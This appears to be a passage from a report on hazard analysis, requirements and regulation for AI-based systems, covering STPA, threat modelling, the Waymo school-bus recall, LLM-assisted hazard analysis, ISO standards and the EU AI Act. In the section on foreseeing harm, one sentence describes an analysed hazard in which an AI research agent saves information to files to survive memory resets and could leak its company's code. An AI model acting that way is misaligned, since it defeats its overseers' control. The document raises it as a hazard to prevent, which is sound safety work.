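|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Its earlier test results | Tests in every condition, including past failures |
| New place of use | Assumptions about signs, weather and people's habits | The assumption list, domain tree and data requirements |
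| New tool for an agent | Limits on what the agent can reach | The threat model and the list of unsafe control actions |
| New supplier of cameras, labels or starting weights | The match between training and use, and trust in the source | Camera comparisons, label audits and supplier threats |
| Change to a neighbouring component | How the rest of the system uses its output | The control-loop analysis of every feature that uses it |
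| Incident, or a monitored value outside its limits | The assumption behind it | Every hazard and requirement that depends on that assumption |

Few companies could repeat the whole analysis for every update. If each requirement lists the assumptions it depends on, engineers can recheck only the requirements whose assumptions the update affects. But they may misjudge which ones those are, so they should also run a fixed set of simulated scenarios on every release, including scenarios that seem unrelated to the update.

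### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no problem around stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

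NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. All those miles came before the August release, so they could not have revealed the fault. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects for the same reason to using past mileage as evidence that the current software is safe.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency knew of only that one incident, but it considered earlier ones likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Waymo also dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September and says it discovered the fault through field monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events.

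In Austin, the school district found violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its bus video. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police officer who said bus drivers had not reported any. The district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, and a district without cameras might never have learned of the violations.

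Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying stopped for a school bus with active signals takes priority over getting out of the way. Texas law already required cars to stay stopped, but the conflict between that duty and the requirement not to block priority vehicles emerged only on the road. A control-loop analysis could have exposed it. Analysts would have listed "the car drives on while the stop arm is out" as an unsafe control action and asked what error in the software's model of the situation could cause it. Simulating a stopped bus before the August release might also have revealed the fault, if the simulation had produced the same wrong prediction.

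Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo gave assurance on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. Koopman counts the update and the 10 December recall as two failed fixes, but the recall report names the November update as the remedy.

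The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. The district's request would have stopped service for a third of the day, but Koopman also suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops near their stop times, which would probably have disrupted service much less. Waymo has since narrowed its domain for other faults. While it worked on permanent remedies in 2026, it tightened its weather limits because cars might drive into standing water, according to NHTSA, and restricted freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones.

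The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January. Waymo's explanation in the recall report does not fit the NTSB's case of 12 January, in which the car passed the bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. It also does not fit Koopman's observation that many of the cars in the videos never visibly slowed down. It seems likely that the hazard had several causes and that the update removed only one.

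On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026) and is still open. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

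The two statements are compatible, and neither shows whether the update worked. Suppose there were 19 violations in the 13 weeks before the update was complete and 20 in the 37 school weeks after it. Most violations would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost two-thirds. Citations depend on someone recording the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

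Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show whether its cars respond correctly to stopped school buses. Waymo (2026) reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. But encounters with stopped school buses make up too few of those miles to affect the average much, and Waymo states in its recall report that the school bus fault caused no collisions.

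Koopman compares Waymo with human drivers more directly, dividing the 24 Waymo violations recorded in Austin by about 200 cars to get a rate of 12 percent, against roughly 1 percent for human drivers. But NHTSA's 2025 figures imply that a Waymo car covers about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a private car. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio from about 12 to about 3. A fairer measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025, but its public summary of the new query does not include that number.

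## How well the analyses work, and what they cost

It is hard to establish how often teams carry out control-loop analyses, how much the analyses find, and whether the findings justify the effort. The claim that such an analysis could have exposed the fault in Waymo's cars was made with hindsight, after the cars had passed the school buses.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, traced the requirements for a learned classifier over 15 months. It sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 proposals. The researchers examined 43 project records, such as scripts, presentations and meeting notes, then interviewed six people. They counted as a requirement any condition the classifier had to meet before people would accept, integrate or use it. They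 found 95 requirements and criteria in the records, of which the project team had explicitly written down 38, or 40 percent.

| Kind | Reconstructed | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities such as speed or traceability | 12 | 6 |
| When an output is acceptable | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the classifier | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |

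A line in a task tracker or a meeting note was enough to count as written down. The interviews revealed another 21 requirements and criteria that were not in the records, and including them lowers the share written down to about a third. However, the researchers inferred the unwritten ones from scripts and results, so the team may never have had some of them in mind.

Most of the requirements also came late. Of the 93 that the researchers could assign to a phase, 57 first appeared after the initial phase, even though the team was already experimenting with models during that phase. Some could hardly have come earlier, because people could often judge a category only when they saw proposals sorted into it. When a list of categories seemed almost finished, somebody rejected it as "not at all what I want". The team could have found other late requirements by asking earlier. It had developed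 the classifier on graphics processors, but the servers that were to run it had none. The product team expected three categories with a score for each and received one category with three scores.

Nobody set a threshold for accepting the classifier. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had not defined one. The researchers found no evidence that anybody had checked whether the results were useful to their intended recipients.

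This is a single project, and the first author worked on it and interviewed colleagues. But the lack of a specification is probably not limited to Brazil. Ferreira and colleagues cite a survey of 188 practitioners in which project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work and documented it mainly in notebooks, files that mix code with comments.

Research on new methods gives little evidence of whether anyone uses them. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, classified 126 papers published up to July 2023. Of these, 74 proposed a solution and 25 validated one, but 20 of the 25 validated a solution that the same paper had proposed. Inventors know how to apply their own method and want it to succeed, so these results may not hold for an ordinary team. The review's list of established methods that the papers applied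 to AI includes STRIDE once and omits FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. This is partly because the search covered only papers with "requirement" in the title, which would miss many papers on hazards.

### Why teams avoid hazard analysis

Developers outside aviation and similar industries rarely analyse hazards, and interviews suggest several reasons. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises studies in which practitioners said that the work takes too much time and paperwork for teams that release software continuously. Many developers also lack training in safety engineering. They would need incentives, resources and managers who believe in the method, but belief is hard to sustain because nothing goes wrong when the method succeeds.

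Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes the company's attempts to spread STPA among its engineers. It is better evidence than interviews because it reports what people did. A three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most of those who came enjoyed it but never tried the method on their own system.

These engineers had examples from their own company and experts to help them, but they still lacked time and found it difficult to draw a useful control structure. In an earlier two-day course, seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to comment usefully. Google has since turned to short recorded lessons with homework, so that engineers begin analysing their own system as they learn.

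### What threat modelling finds and misses

An analysis can report threats that are not real, which lowers its precision, or miss real ones, which lowers its recall. Suppose a team reports 15 threats, 12 of them correct, for a system that has 40. Its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 30 percent. Precision is much easier to measure, because a judge only has to read the team's list. To measure recall, somebody must first establish which threats exist.

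*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram with teams that examined each interaction between elements. The researchers measured precision and the number of threats found. Unlike in the earlier experiment, they did not measure the threats that teams missed, so a team could get a perfect precision score by reporting one obvious threat.

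*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes an industrial case study with two teams. One used STRIDE and documented 27 threats, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, and documented 13. The researchers, who included people from the car industry, judged none of the threats incorrect and gave both teams a precision of 100 percent. That figure excludes 15 of the STRIDE team's threats, which did not describe an attack or the weakness it would exploit and so gave a developer little to act on. If those 15 count as failures, the STRIDE team's precision falls to 44 percent (12 of 27).

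The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats and the eSTRIDE team eight, with four in common. The STRIDE team's list was longer overall, but it seems to have missed half of the high-priority threats on the eSTRIDE team's list. The formula used earlier to estimate missing conditions gives a total of 4 × 8 / 4 = 8 high-priority threats, so the eSTRIDE team would have found them all. That total is too low if some threats are hard for everyone to see. Only one team used each method, so the difference in results may be due to the methods, the people or both. Measuring agreement between teams would require several teams to use the same method on the same system.

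### What STPA finds and costs

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than the traditional methods. The *STPA Primer*, also from the method's developers, says that many experiments have compared STPA with those methods, while few of the older techniques have ever been scientifically evaluated. The lack of evaluation is a fair criticism of FMEA and HAZOP, but it does not show that STPA is better.

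Comparing methods by their number of findings can easily mislead. An FMEA team might write "missed sign" as one row, while an STPA team describes ten scenarios in which the vehicle fails to brake for a sign. Yet both teams may recommend the same safeguard, such as a map of sign locations. A fairer experiment would assign engineers to the methods at random, give them equal time and training, and check how many known faults each team found. The result would still depend on the faults chosen, since a set made up mostly of broken parts would favour FMEA.

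Most figures on effort come from people who use and promote STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a pilot that Google published in 2021. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a later analysis of software that puts road closures on Google Maps. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) covers a programme that selects training materials on generative AI.

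| Analysis | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects behind at least four major incidents |
| Road closures | 26 engineer-hours | Design flaws found before release |
| Training programme | Three people, about 50 hours in total over four months | "Accurate" but "not exhaustive" |

If "part-time" meant half-time, the pilot took about 800 hours, about 30 times as long as the analysis of road closures. The time STPA takes therefore varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Much of the work can also come before the analysis. For Rismani and colleagues' analysis of the insulin pump, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generator, the preparation included eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

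The pilot's result is a judgement made in hindsight. According to Mylius, Google estimated that fixing the defects up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The summary does not give the total number of major incidents, so it is unclear what share would have been prevented. It also mentions no comparison team that spent the same five months on an ordinary design review. Engineers who already know about an outage may look harder for its cause.

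The road-closure analysis is stronger evidence, because it was done before the software was built. The design compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to the map. If an update failed, the closure would be on both lists at the next comparison, so the software would never resend it, and drivers could end up crossing a parade. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a podcast episode, reports that a 90-minute session found about three such gaps after everyone had approved the design. That suggests STPA can find flaws that an ordinary review misses. The example does not show that STPA is better than FMEA, because an engineer who wrote "update fails" in an FMEA table and traced its effects could have found the same flaw.

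Klein and colleagues compare the 26 hours of analysis with the months of work that a flaw can take to fix once the software is in use. If a late repair takes one engineer a month, or 160 hours, the analysis saves time overall when it prevents such a repair in more than about one design in six, which is a low threshold for a complicated system. But the engineers may have picked a promising design to analyse, and they do not report how often an analysis finds nothing.

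Google has also changed the method to save money. In the podcast, its engineers say the original approach expects designers to handle every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant. Google instead weighs how many ways a scenario can arise and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. One engineer suggests that spending a fifth of the cost might remove four-fifths of the problems. This is sensible for a map, but the cheapest problems to fix are not always the most harmful. For example, the maker of the stop-sign vehicle could cheaply remove many false alarms while the vehicle continued to miss signs.

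Google reports that its later analyses took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios, some of which led to quick fixes. It illustrates STPA with an outage from 2021. Software that trims unused computing capacity received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a drastic cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that people could object, but nobody received a notice. An analyst who asked what feedback the engineers got would probably have found this problem. Google described the case after the outage, so it is more useful as an explanation of STPA than as a test of it.

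### Language models as analysts

If time is the main obstacle, a language model could save much of it. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this by using GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. The model then generated 1,159 hazards for these losses in a few minutes, for less than 2 dollars. They also used it to merge similar hazards, supervising how finely it divided them, which reduced the list to 50.

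The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Others would not count as hazards under the STPA handbook's rules. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard, not a state that can lead to a loss. The researchers did not measure how many of the 1,159 entries were correct or how many real hazards were missing.

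The price also excludes the reader's time. Reading 1,159 hazards at one minute each takes 19 hours. The model also generated 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard. At that rate, all 50 hazards would have at least 500 safeguards, but the researchers worked through those for only three hazards. A cheap list can therefore shift work from writing entries to judging them, which needs more expertise.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

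The 98 percent for loss scenarios is hard to accept. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that fails to collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply that a scenario may be linked to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true, but the scenario still has to concern the system under analysis. If the 22 are counted as not useful, at most 27 of the 50 were useful, or 54 percent. Even that may be too high, because two of the published examples are about an autopilot and a broken wing, not the brakes.

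The 78 percent figure for unsafe control actions is more credible because they all concerned the brakes. Two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite found about half or fewer of a model's answers correct, but they used different models, prompts and systems. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on its answers.

Later models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so these error rates are out of date. In October 2026, Ferreira and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare their interviews with the project's records and look for gaps in their reconstruction. It proposed 59 possible gaps, and the first author kept 49. It also drafted 13 summaries of the project's main episodes, and the first author revised 10 of them. This was a by-product of the research, and the only judge knew which suggestions came from the model, but it suggests that a current model can do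 useful requirements work, though an expert still needs to correct it.

None of these figures measures completeness. A model that lists 50 correct hazards but omits a fatal one would score 100 percent. Human experts also omit things. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o match hazards to losses in five of the handbook's examples, it linked needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, a link the handbook's experts had left out. A model can check pairs without tiring, so it is a useful supplement to human analysis even if it makes mistakes, as long as someone reviews what it adds, but relying on the model's list alone is much riskier.

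### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

Hong and colleagues argue that calling a harm an "unintended consequence", as developers often do, shows only that nobody predicted it, not that nobody could have. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), written after a workshop on STPA, describes Leveson's similar view that accidents usually come from hazards the designer did not control. Several cases fit this. For example, Uber's operators had trained for pedestrians who cross away from crossings, but the software had no provision for them.

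The objection is that such cases look obvious only afterwards. A list of 1,159 hazards will contain something that fits almost any accident, especially if some entries are as broad as "the system gives wrong information". A learned component may also do something that nobody has seen a machine do. On this view, a long list does more harm than good, because managers may take its length as proof that the engineers have thought of everything. Klein and colleagues encourage that mistake when they describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list" of all the ways a system can have a loss. Hong and colleagues found that their analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like paperwork.

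Analysts can sometimes describe new behaviour before an agent shows it. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak its code. One of the unsafe control actions is that the agent saves information in files so that the information survives when other software resets the agent's memory. But identifying one such action does not show how many others are missing, and, as with the Brazilian classifier, people sometimes cannot say what is wrong with an output until they see it.

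Part of the dispute is about the word "foreseeable", which can mean either that somebody could have listed the harm or that a team with limited time would have ranked it high enough to act on. A long list easily satisfies the first meaning, but an analysis prevents accidents only if it meets the second.

An experiment could separate the two sides. Analysts would write and rank their list before release, then seal it. After some years, independent judges would compare it with the incidents that had occurred. The judges would also get decoys, which are incidents from unrelated products with the identifying details removed, and would not know which were which. Matches with decoys would show how much of the list's success came from vague wording. If f is the share of incidents that the list really foresaw, d the share of decoys it matches, and h the share of real incidents it matches, then

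h = f + (1 − f)d, so f = (h − d) / (1 − d)

Suppose the list matches 30 of 40 real incidents, or 75 percent. Then f is only about 38 percent if the list also matches 24 of 40 decoys, but 72 percent if it matches 4, which would strongly support the defenders. The judges could repeat the count for the ten highest-ranked entries, since those are the ones a busy team would act on.

The claim about false assurance needs a different test. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a design and give each reviewer either a short or a long list of hazards that omits it. If reviewers with the long list find the flaw less often, or express more confidence in the design, the critics are right about the danger.

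Successful prevention would make an analysis look worse in the first experiment. Suppose a system would have had 40 incidents and its analysts foresaw 30 of them. If the team prevents 28 of the 30, only 12 incidents happen, and 2 of them are on the list. The analysis would appear to have foreseen 17 percent of incidents when it had foreseen 75 percent. Researchers could avoid this by giving old designs to analysts who have not seen the incident records. To test a language model this way, they would need incidents that became public only after its training data ended.

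## What standards and laws ask for

A reviewer who has to approve a system cannot wait years for an experiment with sealed lists, so they have to judge the work from the documents the engineers hand over. Standards and laws largely determine what those documents are. They differ in the kinds of harm they cover, and most let the engineers choose the decisive numbers.

### Standards for road vehicles

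Four documents matter most for the stop-sign vehicle:

| Document | What engineers must do | Evidence | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control hazards that come from malfunctions | Hazard ratings, fault analyses, tests traced to requirements | Harm from a component that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Control hazards that come from the limits of the design | Conditions that trigger errors, and tests showing that the remaining risk is acceptable | Most details of training and data |
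| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components and their data | An argument specific to the project, with data analyses and test results | Hazard analysis, fixed limits on errors |
| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for an autonomous product | Claims, each with evidence and reasoning | The level of performance to reach |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could still act to avoid it. For the strictest rating, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 1 in 100 million per hour. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 1 sign in 100 and the vehicle passes 10 signs an hour. Even with nothing broken, the vehicle misses a sign every 10 hours on average, which is 10 million times the limit for dangerous random hardware failures.

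ISO 26262 also covers mistakes in software, but its methods suit software whose rules programmers have written out. One method is to measure how much of the code the tests have run. Testers can run nearly all the code that evaluates a neural network by processing a single image, whatever the network's weights are.

ISO 21448 fits a detector better, because it covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera blinded by low sun. It applies only where safety depends on the system's awareness of its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards and has a wider scope. For example, it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance, which ISO 21448 does not.

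ISO names three sources of risk in AI components: random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies". A system could miss a stop sign because a bit flipped in the memory that holds the weights, because a labelling program shifted every bounding box, or because the training images contained no tilted signs. Adding a second computer with the same weights would help only with the flipped bit.

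According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so engineers have to write an argument for their own project. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope because it belongs to the work on the whole vehicle. A supplier could therefore deliver a complete file on a detector without mentioning cyclists. A reviewer should be able to trace every limit in that file to a hazard the carmaker identified. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

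The National Academies describe UL 4600 as a good example of how to develop safety cases, which document design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles and requires a threat analysis. A reviewer who receives only documents on accidental harm should ask for the threat analysis.

### Other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. Engineers classify each use of AI by its role in the system and by how far existing safety standards can handle the technology. In Class I, the existing standards are enough. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might qualify, but the stop-sign detector would not. Because a technical report contains no requirements, a supplier's claim to comply with it means very little. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor,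 ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

Aviation has strict guidance for hand-written software but only partial guidance for learned components. Under DO-178C, the main document on airborne software, developers trace code to the requirements it implements, which they cannot do for an individual learned weight. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on learned components that assist people or work alongside them. It proposes "learning assurance", in which developers justify their data, training and tests. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Without an accepted standard, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on what counts as evidence.

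### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are law but do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the start dates as amended in July 2026: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

Neither date directly affects the stop-sign vehicle, which drives in a British city. Even in the EU, Article 2(2) exempts cars from most of the Act, including Articles 9, 10 and 15. The amended wording is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 109, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, only requires legislators to take the high-risk requirements into account when they adopt certain later rules on vehicles. A program that ranks job applicants must meet those requirements in full from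 December 2027.

For products, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, explains that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it. Systems intended solely for convenience or better performance have no safety function. A reviewer should compare the stated purpose with what the system controls.

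| Article | What providers must do | Evidence | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable" | A risk analysis that the provider keeps up to date, and tests against limits set beforehand | The method, the limits and who judges |
| 10, data | Use relevant and "sufficiently representative" data for training, validation and testing | Records of where the data came from, how people labelled them, what they assume and what they lack | How much is sufficient |
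| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and measures against attacks | What level is appropriate |

An FMEA or STPA could supply much of the analysis for the European Commission's *Article 9*, but the article's wording has gaps. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could therefore leave out a serious risk because it can do nothing about it, so a reviewer should ask for a list of the risks left out this way. One paragraph requires measures only against risks from intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks that the provider has evaluated, including those from foreseeable misuse, so it is safer to plan for both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

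The rule that providers must set limits before testing is useful because it helps prevent them from choosing a measure after seeing which ones gave good results. A team that tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of giving a good result by luck, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one to report.

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains no such limits. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and providers declare their own accuracy. A single overall figure might satisfy the wording even if the error rate is high at night. Article 15 also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Prompt injection is not named, but it falls under the general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs.

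### Harmonised standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details. If a system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

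The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, EN 18286. According to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), this standard covers the provider's quality management system, which is the subject of Article 17. Providers still have to justify their own interpretation of Articles 9, 10 and 15.

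To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry will then wait for the next version. The first version could therefore contain errors that somebody has already pointed out. Several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman also called for more openness.

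### What "sufficiently representative" can mean in a test

The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* describes the required data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The law itself requires data to be only "sufficiently" representative, and complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". A checklist based on the summary would include a requirement that no data set can meet. The law also requires providers to take account of the setting in which people will use the system.

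One might take "representative" to mean that each condition has the same share of the data as it has in use. For a test, that is neither necessary nor ideal. Take the detector that misses 1 percent of signs by day and 20 percent at night, on a vehicle that meets 30 percent of its signs at night. Engineers who know that share can weight the results, so they are free to choose how many night images to test. With nᵢ images in condition i, the standard error of the weighted miss rate is

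√(Σ pᵢ²eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / nᵢ)

With 1,000 images, 300 of them taken at night, the engineers would estimate a miss rate of about 6.7 percent, give or take 1.5 percentage points. If 630 of the images were taken at night, the margin would fall to 1.2 points, because the night results are less certain than the day results. The second test set gives the better estimate even though it exaggerates the share of night driving.

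"Sufficiently" is easier to define in relation to a limit. Let uᵢ be the highest miss rate in condition i that is consistent with the test results, and q the share of signs that the vehicle meets in conditions the test left out. The detector might miss every one of those signs, so the test supports only the claim that

E ≤ Σ pᵢuᵢ + q

Suppose the limit is 2 percent, and tests of an improved detector put its miss rate below 0.5 percent by day and below 3 percent at night. The combined miss rate is then at most 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.25 percent, which leaves about 0.75 percent for everything untested. If roadworks and tilted signs account for 1 percent of approaches and the test included neither, the detector might miss all of them, so the data are not representative enough to support this limit, however many images there are. They would be good enough for a limit of 3 percent.

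Engineers must estimate pᵢ and q using data from the place of use, such as a random sample of approaches. Article 10 allows data sets to meet the criteria in combination. Read literally, this rule would allow a developer to put every night image in the training set and none in the test set, so a reviewer should check that the test set meets the criteria on its own.

When the data concern groups of people, such as job applicants, the limit has to hold for each group separately, because errors in a small group barely change the average.

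### How a safety case ties the analyses together

Paterson and colleagues explain that engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. It has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions, and one that marks a claim still lacking support. A much shortened case for the stop-sign vehicle might look like this:

- Claim: the vehicle is acceptably safe at stop signs
  - Context: the operational design domain
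  - Claim: the engineers have identified how it could fail to stop
    - Evidence: failure mode table, control-loop analysis, threat model
  - Claim: fewer than 1 approach in 10,000 has a dangerously long run of misses
    - Assumption: the test approaches represent the city's roads
    - Evidence: 30,000 approaches without such a run
  - Claim: the vehicle withstands the attacks in the threat model
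    - Evidence: tests with stickers and tilted signs, checks on software updates
  - Claim: somebody will notice if an assumption becomes false
    - Evidence: a monitoring plan and the name of the person responsible

The 30,000 approaches are of little use unless someone can justify the limit of 1 in 10,000, and that justification comes from the hazard analysis. A reviewer can test such links by following one danger through the case. For example, a sign that hangs from one bolt should appear in the threat model, the data requirements and the test results. If any of these omits it, the case has a gap, even if each document looks complete.

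Doubt also adds up over a long argument. If a case needs ten claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent, assuming the doubts are independent. One false claim does not necessarily make the vehicle dangerous, but the reviewer should know which claims have no backup.

Engineers can save work by filling in a standard argument pattern, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

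### Whether compliance replaces judgement

Critics worry that engineers will produce the required documents and stop thinking about the danger. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists yes-or-no items for demonstrating compliance, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness test reports. A detector that misses half of all signs at night could earn a "yes" on both if the provider recorded that result in the required documents.

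A safety case can fail in the same way. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot duct, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Defenders of standards can reply that relying on judgement without documents is often worse. Uber's group had no safety division, and nobody had to justify in writing why the vehicle's emergency braking should depend on an attentive operator. A standard also gives an engineer grounds for delaying a release when managers are impatient. Some of these rules also require judgement. Under Article 9, for example, somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

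This is a good argument for having standards but not for trusting a particular file, since the Nimrod had a safety case too. A reviewer can ask the engineers what the analysis changed. If they did it seriously, they can probably point to a limit they tightened or a release they postponed. Before a test, the reviewer can also ask which result would make them withdraw the claim. The test will not be evidence for the claim if they cannot name one.
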